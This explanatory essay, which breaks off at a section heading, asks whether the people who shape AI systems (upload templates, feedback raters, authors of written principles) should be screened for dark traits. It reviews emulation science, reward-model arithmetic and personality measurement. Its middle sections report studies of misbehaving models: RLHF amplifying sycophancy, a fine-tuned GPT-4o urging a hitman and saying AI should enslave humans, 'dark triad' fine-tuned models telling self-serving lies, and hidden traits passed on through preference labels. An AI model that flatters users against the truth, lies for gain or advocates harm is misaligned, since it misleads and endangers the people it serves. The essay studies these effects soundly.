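# Screening the people whose minds or judgments shape powerful AI systems

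## Where would a person's mind or judgment enter a powerful AI system?

Screening means testing or investigating people before deciding whether to give them a role. Police forces, armies and intelligence services do it routinely. Since at least 2020, a few researchers have proposed screening the people from whom an AI system takes its judgment or, in a more speculative case, its whole mind. They worry that someone who enjoys hurting others, or doesn't care about them, could pass that disposition on to a system with more power than any individual has had.

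A laboratory that wants to build an AI system around one person may have a volunteer with good references and reassuring answers to every questionnaire. The screener must accept or reject the volunteer on that evidence, which is only loosely related to how the volunteer would behave with great power and nobody able to intervene. The screener may therefore accept a dangerous candidate or reject a harmless one. The odds of these errors depend on three quantities. The base rate is the share of candidates who have the trait being screened for, before any testing. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it passes.

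How much harm a screening mistake could do depends on the person's role. Companies already pay raters, whose judgments of AI outputs help train a model, and have authors who write the principles a model should follow. A laboratory might also copy someone's brain, which is hypothetical, or build a powerful system that imitates or multiplies one chosen person's reasoning, which is still mostly a proposal.

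### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would produce a computer copy of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. The person copied is called the template.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording, mapping and modelling. While the subject is alive, researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can, and ideally stimulate some of them to see how the others respond. After the subject dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct the tracing, which produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then write a program whose simulated neurons have those connections, tune it until its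 activity matches the recordings, and attach it to a virtual or robotic body. Slicing destroys the brain, so with present methods all tests and interviews of the living candidate have to be finished beforehand.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's outputs, from a simulation, which matches only the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. For screening, this means that good evidence about the diarist's character is also evidence about what an emulation of her would do in a situation she never faced. It is much weaker evidence about the diary model, which may behave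 differently from her in situations the diary doesn't cover.

This work has barely begun in humans. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. No one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The largest complete map so far is of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, as the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reported in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

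The best-known claim to have uploaded an animal also involves a fruit fly. In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded one, based on a video in which a virtual fly walks, grooms itself and eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. A model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a connectome, reacts to simulated sugar and dust. A few of its output neurons select a behaviour, but the walking comes from separate controllers that could already produce it. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. That seems right, so the video can't show whether the copied wiring does anything important.

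For a screener, the virtual fly's omissions are more interesting than its size. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and a wiring map, or connectome, couldn't supply them alone. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. Temper, habit and the effects of experience presumably depend on details like these. A copy of a person without those details might run, and even talk, but lack the character that the screener tested.

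The phrase "digital twin" can mislead here. Stanford University announced in November 2026 that it would build a digital twin of the human brain from about 14,000 hours of scans of roughly 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). The planned twin is a general model of the brain, not a copy of one person's, and the project's main instrument, functional MRI, can't distinguish individual neurons.

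Opinions differ widely on when human uploads might arrive. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, gives them little chance in the near term, citing past projects that fell short. It suggests they will come, if at all, in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work), and says AI could bring them forward. A researcher who goes by davidad thinks his plan might deliver human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. But in the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* he gives about a 70% chance of trouble with the proteins in neurons' membranes. These proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and current scans mostly fail to identify them.

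His plan is attractive because it could speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, which might otherwise not keep pace with AI itself. Uploaded researchers could work many times faster than living ones. If general AI comes first, though, raters and written principles will already have shaped the systems that help to build the first uploads.

### Learning a person from the outside

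*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay, proposes that someone without a brain scanner could try to reach a similar result by watching the person. It argues that if you scanned your brain and ran the copy faster than the original, the copy would be more capable than you but would very likely still care about you at least a little. For some people, though not for everyone, the copy's loyalty would be nearly perfect. The essay also argues that in practice it is very hard to build a smarter agent that shares a person's aims by any other means, because a machine that served you well enough across enough situations would have to model you so closely that it contained something like an emulation of you.

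The essay's practical plan is to train a program to predict one person's actions, aided by recordings from that person's brain and body. Early in training the recordings are recent, so prediction is easy. Later the program gets increasingly old recordings, so it has to model how the person decides because it can no longer read off a decision already made. The plan requires training from scratch because a large existing model might start out smarter than the person it was supposed to imitate.

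The essay acknowledges gaps in this approach. Predicting a person is harder than being one, so a very good predictor might contain a capable planner with aims of its own, like an actress who plays a part without sharing the character's wishes. The training environment would also have to supply everything about the outside world that affects the person's actions, so that the program has only the person to predict. The essay calls this the biggest obstacle and says its difficulty is unknown. Such a system would also probably cost far more to run than an equally capable AI built in the ordinary way.

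The essay's goal is for one system to share the aims of one person, rather than to align with "human values" in general. By that standard, a faithful imitation of a cruel person is a success. Even if the method worked, then, safety would depend entirely on the choice of person. The essay's preferred outcome is a world of many competing emulations. There would be no single template to choose, so screening would have to work more like a licence for anyone who wanted a copy.

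Another proposal uses a person's reasoning without trying to reproduce the person. In iterated distillation and amplification, devised by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, someone answers hard questions by giving parts of each problem to several copies of an AI assistant. A new assistant is then trained to imitate the answers of the whole team. The person then works with copies of the improved assistant, and the cycle repeats. Each new assistant learns from answers that the same person or small group put together, so a skew in their judgment could be passed on through many rounds.

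### Rating answers and writing principles

The people who shape today's systems mostly do more modest work, writing and rating answers. Training from human feedback starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Such a model can continue almost any passage, but it isn't reliably helpful. Staff or contractors write examples of good answers, and the model learns to produce answers like them. Raters then compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the best one, following the company's instructions.

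A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answers raters prefer. The language model then generates many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A rater therefore influences the finished system only indirectly. Her choices matter to the extent that the reward model learns a pattern from them that then affects answers to questions no rater saw. She is also one of many raters, so the company can check her work against her colleagues' and discard it. It has no comparable group against which to check a template.

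Human ratings are slow and expensive, so companies now let AI models do part of the judging, and somebody has to write down what those models should look for. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced a method of this kind in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written list of principles (a "constitution") and revises it. A model also compares pairs of answers by the same principles, in place of a human rater, so one sentence in the constitution can affect more comparisons than a rater makes in a career.

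The case for screening the authors is weaker than it sounds because their influence passes through a text, which other people can check in a way they can't check an upload. Colleagues can read the document and remove a bad principle without knowing anything about the personality of whoever wrote it. If the company publishes the document, the public can read it too.

### The proposal to screen

Althaus and Baumann (2020) make the fullest argument for screening in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of the dark traits, which are lasting tendencies to disregard or harm others, chiefly psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. They start from the history of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have had such traits and who all used supreme power to do enormous harm. Advanced technology could remove some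 of the limits on such a ruler. For example, a dictator who could upload his mind would not have to die.

Althaus and Baumann's case for screening uploads builds on a scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, in which emulations outcompete biological people and come to shape the economy and politics. If that happened, the first few brains scanned would have an outsized influence on what followed. They think it could be disastrous if one of those brains belonged to a malevolent person. But because someone will choose the first templates, which is impossible for a whole human population, they also think a good test at that point could leave the new population with far less malevolence than the old one. They add that competition might later change the mix of personalities.

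They extend the argument to AI systems that rely on a "human-in-the-loop", a person whose feedback steers increasingly capable AI. Iterated distillation and amplification is their example. They argue that whoever fills that position would have great leverage over the long-term future. They would screen the members even if a jury or a parliament filled the position.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism "fairly weak". They want researchers to develop screening tests that a clever candidate can't manipulate, because the existing ones are easy to fool. They acknowledge that any test would wrongly flag some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones, and that a government could use an official test of malevolence to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

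Their historical evidence concerns heads of state, so it applies to some of these roles better than others. A template whose copies come to run much of an economy is a good deal like a ruler, and the single overseer of an amplification scheme may be too. A rater who compares answers alongside hundreds of others commands nobody, so the case for screening her has to rest on something else, such as the quality of the ratings.

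The burden of screening is another reason to treat templates and contract raters differently. Althaus and Baumann compare screening to a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators may interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph. They argue that people accept this intrusion because the stakes are high. The comparison seems fair for a handful of templates, but such screening is hard to imagine for several thousand contract raters.

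## How much of a person's character reaches the system?

A faithful upload would inherit everything about the original person that affects her behaviour, including whatever the screener missed. If she is patient with colleagues but vindictive towards anyone who crosses her, every copy would be too, so running more copies would not dilute her vindictiveness.

A rater's character affects the system only through her choices between answers, which the company pools with other people's, so much of her character may have no effect on it.

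### A thousand copies and a thousand raters

Survey statisticians have long had a way to work out how many independent opinions a crowd contains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply it to raters. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that uses raters' choices.) Suppose N raters work in clusters of n, and judgments within a cluster have a correlation of ρ. Together they are worth

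N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, and they count as about 48. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the figure directly for people who rate AI answers.

A thousand fresh copies of one template would form a single cluster with a correlation of 1, so by the same formula they would count as one person. Asking a second copy to check the first one's work would add little, because both would have the same blind spots. The copies would become less alike as their experiences differed, though presumably more slowly in temperament than in opinions. A group made from different templates would be less uniform.

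Systems that imitate one person from the outside, such as the model trained on a diary, fall somewhere between an upload and a pool of raters.

### From votes to reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. Each answer gets a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

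P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer an even chance. Turned round, the formula gives the reward gap that fits a given share of votes:

r_A − r_B = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose that honest raters prefer A with probability p, and that a fraction f of all raters always choose B. A then wins (1 − f)p of the votes. With p = 0.8 and no biased raters, the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a tenth of the raters always choose B, the reward model still scores A higher, but A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the gap to ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94.

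B overtakes A only when A's share drops below one half, which happens once f exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). If honest raters prefer A 80% of the time (p = 0.8), f must exceed 37.5% of the raters. If they prefer A only 55% of the time, about 9% is enough.

| Honest raters who prefer A | Reward gap, no biased raters | Reward gap, 10% always choose B | Biased share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.77 | 47% |
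| 80% | 1.39 | 0.94 | 37.5% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.34 | 23% |
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.02 | 9% |

Oddly, the gap shrinks most where honest raters nearly all agree. This matters less than it seems to because of how training uses the gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result for ideal training, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high-scoring answers.

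This example uses β = 10, chosen only for illustration, and a language model that starts out equally likely to give A or B. On the question where honest raters split 80 to 20, the trained model gives A more than 99.9% of the time, even if a tenth of the raters always choose B. On the question where they split 55 to 45, it gives A 88% of the time if all the raters are honest and 45% if a tenth always choose B. A few biased raters therefore have the most effect on questions where honest raters are closely split.

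A company would struggle to notice them on those same questions. When raters are divided over two replies to a grieving user, a rater who prefers the colder one looks like an ordinary dissenter. She would stand out at once if she preferred wrong arithmetic.

A rater who always chooses B is an extreme case, since a callous person would more plausibly lean towards some answers than choose them every time. In the example, even a fairly large group of raters with such a leaning has a small effect. If a tenth of the raters are ten percentage points less likely than the others to choose A, A's share falls from 55% to 54%, and the trained model gives A 83% of the time instead of 88%.

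Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging over more raters removes quirks that differ from rater to rater but leaves any bias that many of them share. They are concerned with biases caused by stressful working conditions, which they propose as a hypothesis to test, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, is probably a bias of this kind. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a false answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The team then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from increased, sycophancy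 rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest.

The experiment measured reward models, not people, but the obvious source is raters who like to see agreement. If so, a mild weakness common among decent people, which screening for dark traits would not catch, has reached AI systems more surely than a rare vice is likely to.

Simple pooling at least gives each rater one vote per comparison. Some newer methods instead try to maximize the average satisfaction of raters with differing preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest rater can do far more damage under these methods. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everybody else pretends to strongly like a feature of the answers that nobody, including her, cares about. In the worst case, the resulting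 system is almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

They also prove that a general fix can sacrifice much of the benefit. With k raters, any method that never rewards lying can end up achieving as little as 1/k of what was possible. Under extra assumptions, a method based on the median of the raters' estimated preferences does better, because one extreme report can't move a median very far. These are worst-case results and don't measure how often raters scheme, but they do suggest that a manipulative rater who understands the method is more dangerous than one who is merely cold.

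### When narrow training spreads

The vote arithmetic treats each question separately, but training a language model on one topic can change its answers on others. A bias confined to a few kinds of question might therefore spread.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about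 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The control experiments are more useful for thinking about raters. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for teaching for example, the same code did not produce similar misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Owain Evans, one of the team, gives a related explanation in an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi: fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing. On this account, a model that learns to slip flaws into a stranger's code is learning to play someone who would do that.

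If Evans is right, a rater's bias could matter beyond the questions she rated, provided it was consistent enough to suggest a character, which is a demanding condition. The cause of the effect is still in dispute, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rival explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another. It also reports that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice produces models that give directly harmful recommendations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across test questions. Consistently cruel ratings therefore wouldn't necessarily make a model cruel, and any misbehaviour they caused might not appear in all its answers.

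The training data in these experiments was also far more uniformly flawed than what a company gets from its raters. All 6,000 programming answers had a flaw, whereas a biased rater's choices are mixed with everyone else's. Most of the training sets were also synthetic. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used wrong answers written by people. Training on those answers produced broad misalignment, but the misaligned answers also tended to be incoherent, so it is hard to tell whether the model had acquired a bad character or was damaged.

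### Training a model on dark answers

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, set out to give models a dark character directly. They first studied 318 adults aged 19 to 77, recruited online. The participants completed a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and another on empathy. They also judged 20 moral dilemmas, played games of risk and stealth, and decided whether to mislead another player for gain.

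Because of technical problems, only 277 people had complete data. The team predicted each person's dark scores from the rest of their data, and tested the method on people left out when fitting it. It accounted for about 54% of the variation in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism, but did slightly worse than guessing the average for narcissism. Most of the predictive power came from the empathy questionnaire, and none of the games or dilemmas improved the predictions for psychopathy.

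For the second study, the team turned published personality questionnaires into training data. The Machiavellian set had 36 statements, each paired with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever gave the darkest score. The narcissism set had 40 statements and the psychopathy set had 64, but the team left out 20 of the psychopathy statements for OpenAI's models because of the company's usage rules. The team also combined all three into a fourth set and made a "light" version of each of the four by reversing the answers. They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each of the eight sets, which gave 56 new models, and ran the tests on each one five times.

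| Measure | Original models | Trained on all the dark items | Trained on the 36 Machiavellian items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.99 | 4.22 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.57 | 3.86 |
| Accepts harm that no greater good excuses | 22% | 44% | 54% |
| Accepts harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 72% | 71% |
| Self-serving lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.44 | 1.43 |

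The test questionnaire shared no items with the training sets, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. Lulla and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta-squared, roughly the share of the variation associated with a model's training. It was 0.65 for the overall dark score, 0.52 for dilemmas in which harm serves a greater good, 0.32 for self-serving lies and only 0.05 for honesty that helps the other player. These figures compare all nine groups of models, including the light ones, so the gap between the dark and light extremes accounts for part of their size.

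The training seems to have instilled general nastiness more than three distinct personalities, although Lulla and colleagues conclude that each kind of training reproduced the matching human profile. Every dark group scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the team had trained it on, and the Machiavellian models scored higher on psychopathy than the models trained on the psychopathy questionnaire (3.86 against 3.58). The comparison with narcissistic people is even weaker, because the human data predicted narcissism poorly.

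The models were also poor at following other instructions because they had adapted so closely to the short answers in their training data, and a company would notice that before release. Nearly all the tests required a number or a yes-or-no choice, so they provide little evidence of how such a model would behave over a long task.

The main limitation for screening is that the models weren't trained on any real person's character. The training data didn't include the 318 participants' answers, and the team chose the darkest reply to every statement. Even someone with a high psychopathy score would disagree with some of those statements. A rater also mostly compares answers about recipes, tax forms and broken code, where her feelings about other people rarely come up. Thirty-six items may have been enough only because they all trained the models in the same direction.

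### Traits in unrelated data

Models can sometimes pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. In the original 2025 experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes came to favour cats as well. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, so it is debatable how widely the effect applies.

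In that experiment the biased model wrote the training data, but a rater only picks between answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) is therefore more relevant to raters. In it, a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy of the same model, told to love a particular animal, chose the best and worst list for each prompt. Training the neutral model on those choices shifted its preference towards the animal, and training it on the reversed choices shifted its preference away. The effect was weakest for pandas, and a second round of training sometimes strengthened it.

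The team read this judge's internal probabilities and compared them with those of an unbiased judge, which separated the animal's slight influence from everything else that makes one list of numbers look better than another. A person acting as judge wouldn't have this help. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, did without it and used the judge's full score, as ordinary training does. Small models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each attempt against seven others.

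In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the model's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Judges passed on their preference by favouring made-up words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size.

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions and told the judges that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, six of twelve set-ups showed a clear shift in how the model described its own manner, but two of the six shifts were away from the judge's disposition. Any effect on the model's choices between descriptions of itself was about one percentage point at most.

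The most important result for human raters is that Kim and Choi could no longer detect any transfer when the judge was a different model from the one being trained, whether from another company or just larger. These judges still showed their biases, but they favoured different words and numbers, which didn't push the model in the same direction. Kim and Choi didn't test people, but a person resembles a language model far less than two language models resemble each other, so it would be surprising if a cruel rater could pass on her cruelty by choosing between lists of numbers.

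AI judges are a more realistic worry, because a company may well use a version of a model to judge that same model. But in Kim and Choi's experiment, the judge's disposition came from a short instruction that any colleague could have read and deleted.

To measure how much of an ordinary rater's character reaches a model, researchers would need to give working raters a questionnaire on dark traits, train one model on the choices of the high scorers and another on those of the low scorers, and compare the two models on questions that neither group had rated. None of these teams did that. Lulla and colleagues came closest. They profiled 318 people and trained 56 models, but they did not ask the people to rate an AI's answers.

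## Which traits would a screener look for, and how well can they be measured?

Psychologists have measured dark traits for decades, mostly in students, prisoners and online volunteers, so a laboratory could buy a ready-made test for its templates or raters. But the most dangerous template would probably not resemble a typical prisoner, and a test good enough to compare large groups can still measure one candidate poorly.

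### Four traits and a common core

The essay *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. The definition covers both a torturer who enjoys his work and an official who orders the torture and thinks no more about it. Researchers usually study four malevolent traits, which they measure by asking people how strongly they agree with statements like these from published questionnaires.

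| Trait | What it consists of | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Lack of empathy and guilt, often with recklessness | "I tend not to worry about the morality of my actions" |
| Machiavellianism | A cynical view of people and a calculated use of them | It is wise to "keep track of information that you can use against people later" |
| Narcissism | Self-importance, entitlement and a readiness to exploit others | "I insist on getting the respect I deserve" |
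| Sadism | Pleasure in causing or watching suffering | "Watching a fistfight excites me" |
| Dark factor (D) | The tendency that the dark traits are thought to share | I would like to "make some people suffer", even if I went to hell with them |

People who score high on one of the four traits tend to score high on the others. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) argues that a single tendency, called the dark factor or D, underlies them all, much as general intelligence underlies performance on different mental tests. Someone with high D pursues her own benefit while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. The benefit could be money, status or the pleasure of seeing someone suffer.

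To measure D, the tendency that dark traits have in common, researchers took statements from questionnaires on 12 of these traits and collected answers from nearly 159,000 visitors to a website. They kept the 70 statements that best reflected D, and also made versions with 35 and 16 statements. In new samples, D accounted for about 85% of what the answers had in common. The researchers acknowledge that their selection probably raised that figure, because it favoured statements that reflect D over those specific to one trait.

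The justifying beliefs make a high D score harder for a screener to interpret. D had a correlation above 0.9 with seeing the world as a "competitive jungle", where 1 would be a perfect match. One statement in the jungle questionnaire says that you sometimes have to be ruthless in a dog-eat-dog world. Somebody who grew up in a violent neighbourhood might agree from experience without ever having exploited anyone. A high D score is therefore a reason to ask more questions, including which of the dark traits produced it.

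### Callous and in control

The best-known measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads the available files and rates 20 features as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), so the total runs from 0 to 40. Most researchers classify a person who scores 30 or above as a psychopath.

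The Checklist's features fall mainly into two groups. Factor 1 has eight, including superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, irresponsibility, a bad temper and a history of delinquency. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core of aversive personality* similarly separates meanness from disinhibition, and points out that disinhibition isn't harmful to others in itself.

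A laboratory can keep out impulsive offenders more easily than callous people who aren't reckless. An ordinary background check will usually reveal an impulsive offender's convictions, dismissals and quarrels with former colleagues. *What is malevolence?* calls it "somewhat reassuring" that callousness and recklessness tend to go together, because reckless people are bad at gaining power and keeping it. But callous people who aren't reckless can hold a job, keep their friends and behave well through months of interviews, so most of the evidence an employer normally relies on will be in their favour.

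The Checklist's total score is badly suited to finding them. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) traces this problem to the Checklist's origins. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as people who seem normal but lack normal emotion, and who may never commit a crime. Hare drew on this description but developed his Checklist in prisons and gave more weight to criminality. Its features include juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. A candidate who got full marks on all eight Factor 1 features and zero on the other twelve would total only 16, which is also well below the 25 that some researchers use to identify milder cases. A screener who used the Checklist would therefore have to look at the Factor 1 score separately.

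Short questionnaires have the same problem in a less obvious form. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* used two of them to measure psychopathy, because one is closer to callousness and the other to impulsive, antisocial behaviour. The second includes the statement "People often say I'm out of control", but the person a laboratory should fear most could honestly disagree with it. D is closer to what a screener would look for. Moshagen and colleagues dropped statements such as "I avoid dangerous situations" because answers to them had little to do with answers to the other statements.

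In one experiment, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism all predicted cheating when cheats were unlikely to get caught. When punishment was likely, only psychopathy did. Machiavellian people apparently adjust to supervision. A laboratory can observe its candidates only while it has power over them, but the copies of a template might later have nobody able to punish them.

### Candidates who fit the target badly

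Althaus and Baumann want to screen out people with very high levels of the dark traits. Some candidates without these traits would still be dangerous, and others have both the traits and sincere moral beliefs.

A fanatic might love her family, dislike violence and be certain that unbelievers deserve to suffer. She could truthfully say that hurting people would make her uncomfortable. *What is malevolence?* notes that a person can believe in punishment for its own sake on purely intellectual or ideological grounds, without a vengeful temperament. A D questionnaire might catch some fanatics through the beliefs they use to justify harm, since D correlates at about 0.6 with wanting dominant groups to oppress weaker ones. It would probably miss this one, although copies of her could do as much harm as copies of a sadist. To find her, a screener would have to ask what she believes, whom she thinks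 deserves to suffer and what she would do about it if she could.

A kind but gullible candidate would rightly pass a test for dark traits, but somebody else could still use her. If a manipulative argument worked on one fresh copy of her, it would presumably work on every other fresh copy, so a manipulator would have to succeed only once. The laboratory would also need to test her judgment, for example by having people try to talk her into things.

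The hardest candidate to judge has dark traits and real moral convictions. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of Stalin, who repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. Hitler was a vegetarian on moral grounds and described slaughterhouses at dinner to put his colleagues off meat. The essay also discusses Amy Carlson, a cult leader who usually believed she was a deity called Mother God. At least twice she admitted she was an ordinary person, once in tears in front of her followers, which suggests that she meant what she said the rest of the time.

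Some narcissists take pride in how caring they are. The essay says it was written partly because of bad experiences with highly narcissistic and manipulative people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. A candidate's years of charitable work, even if sincere, are therefore weaker evidence about her character than they appear.

Dark traits come in degrees and most people probably have a little of them, so having one doesn't make someone a villain. The essay cites evidence that people partly recognise their own dark traits and often dislike them. A woman who knows that she feels little empathy, and keeps strict rules because of it, may be safer than a fanatic. A laboratory choosing someone whose mind will be the template for an AI can still reject her, because it needs very few people and can choose someone else. The same rule would be hard to defend for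 a job comparing AI answers about recipes.

### How many people have these traits?

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults, leaving out prisoners and patients. They estimate that overall 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, but the figure varies a great deal with the test and the people who took it.

| Group or instrument | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
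|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| Checklist or one of its versions | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| All other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |

Estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, which is far more variation than chance would produce. One reason is that researchers have to choose a cutoff, because most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is an extreme of normal personality, like being very tall, with no natural boundary. In three of the studies, they counted people as psychopathic if they scored more than two standard deviations above average on a questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference group will always be above that cutoff, however kind or cruel its members are.

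The 12.9% figure is the least reliable of these. It comes from three studies covering 668 people, and Sanz-García and colleagues advise treating it with caution. One study tested American managers and executives, another tested Australian purchasing staff, and the third tested people at an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of them low-level employees. *What is malevolence?* calls the high rate unsurprising because managers have power over others, but we can't learn much about leaders from such a mixed sample.

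The essay also argues for the 4.5% figure over the Checklist's 1.2%, because the people of concern don't usually have criminal convictions. That is a fair criticism of the Checklist, but it doesn't make the higher figure right. When Sanz-García and colleagues adjusted for the kind of people in each sample, the difference between instruments fell just short of statistical significance, so some of the gap may come from who took which test. In a later study, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), three of the four researchers and a new colleague applied six definitions of psychopathy to 682 adults and found low rates on all six.

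The choice of definition matters even more for narcissistic personality disorder, the clinical diagnosis. *What is malevolence?* describes a survey of 43,093 American adults in which 6.2% had at least five of the nine symptoms, at least one of which caused trouble at work or in relationships. When other researchers counted only symptoms that caused distress or impairment, the rate in the same survey fell to 1.0%. A review that used the stricter figure put the overall rate at 1.9%. This requirement is a poor fit for screening because it excludes narcissists whose symptoms cause them no trouble, and they are more likely to reach positions of influence.

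Surveys of D give more startling numbers. *What is malevolence?* examined the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to the 16-item version:

- 16.7% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they went to hell with them.
- 21.1% would take a punch if someone they disliked got two.
- 11.8% denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.
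- 14.5% strongly agreed that it is wise to collect information to use against people.

These figures don't mean that a sixth of humanity is sadistic. Someone who agrees with the first statement may be thinking of a man who abused her. The essay says that perhaps 4% of respondents weren't sincere, but suggests that more people hide such feelings than invent them. It calls for research into how people understand the questions. Far fewer people give dark answers throughout. Among people who chose to take the test on D's own website, only about 3% score at least as high as someone who gives the second-darkest of the five answers to every statement.

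A screener might reasonably assume that between 1% and 5% of ordinary applicants are a serious concern, although this range comes from cut-offs designed for other purposes. Anywhere in that range, even a fairly accurate test would flag many harmless people.

### Measuring people who tell the truth

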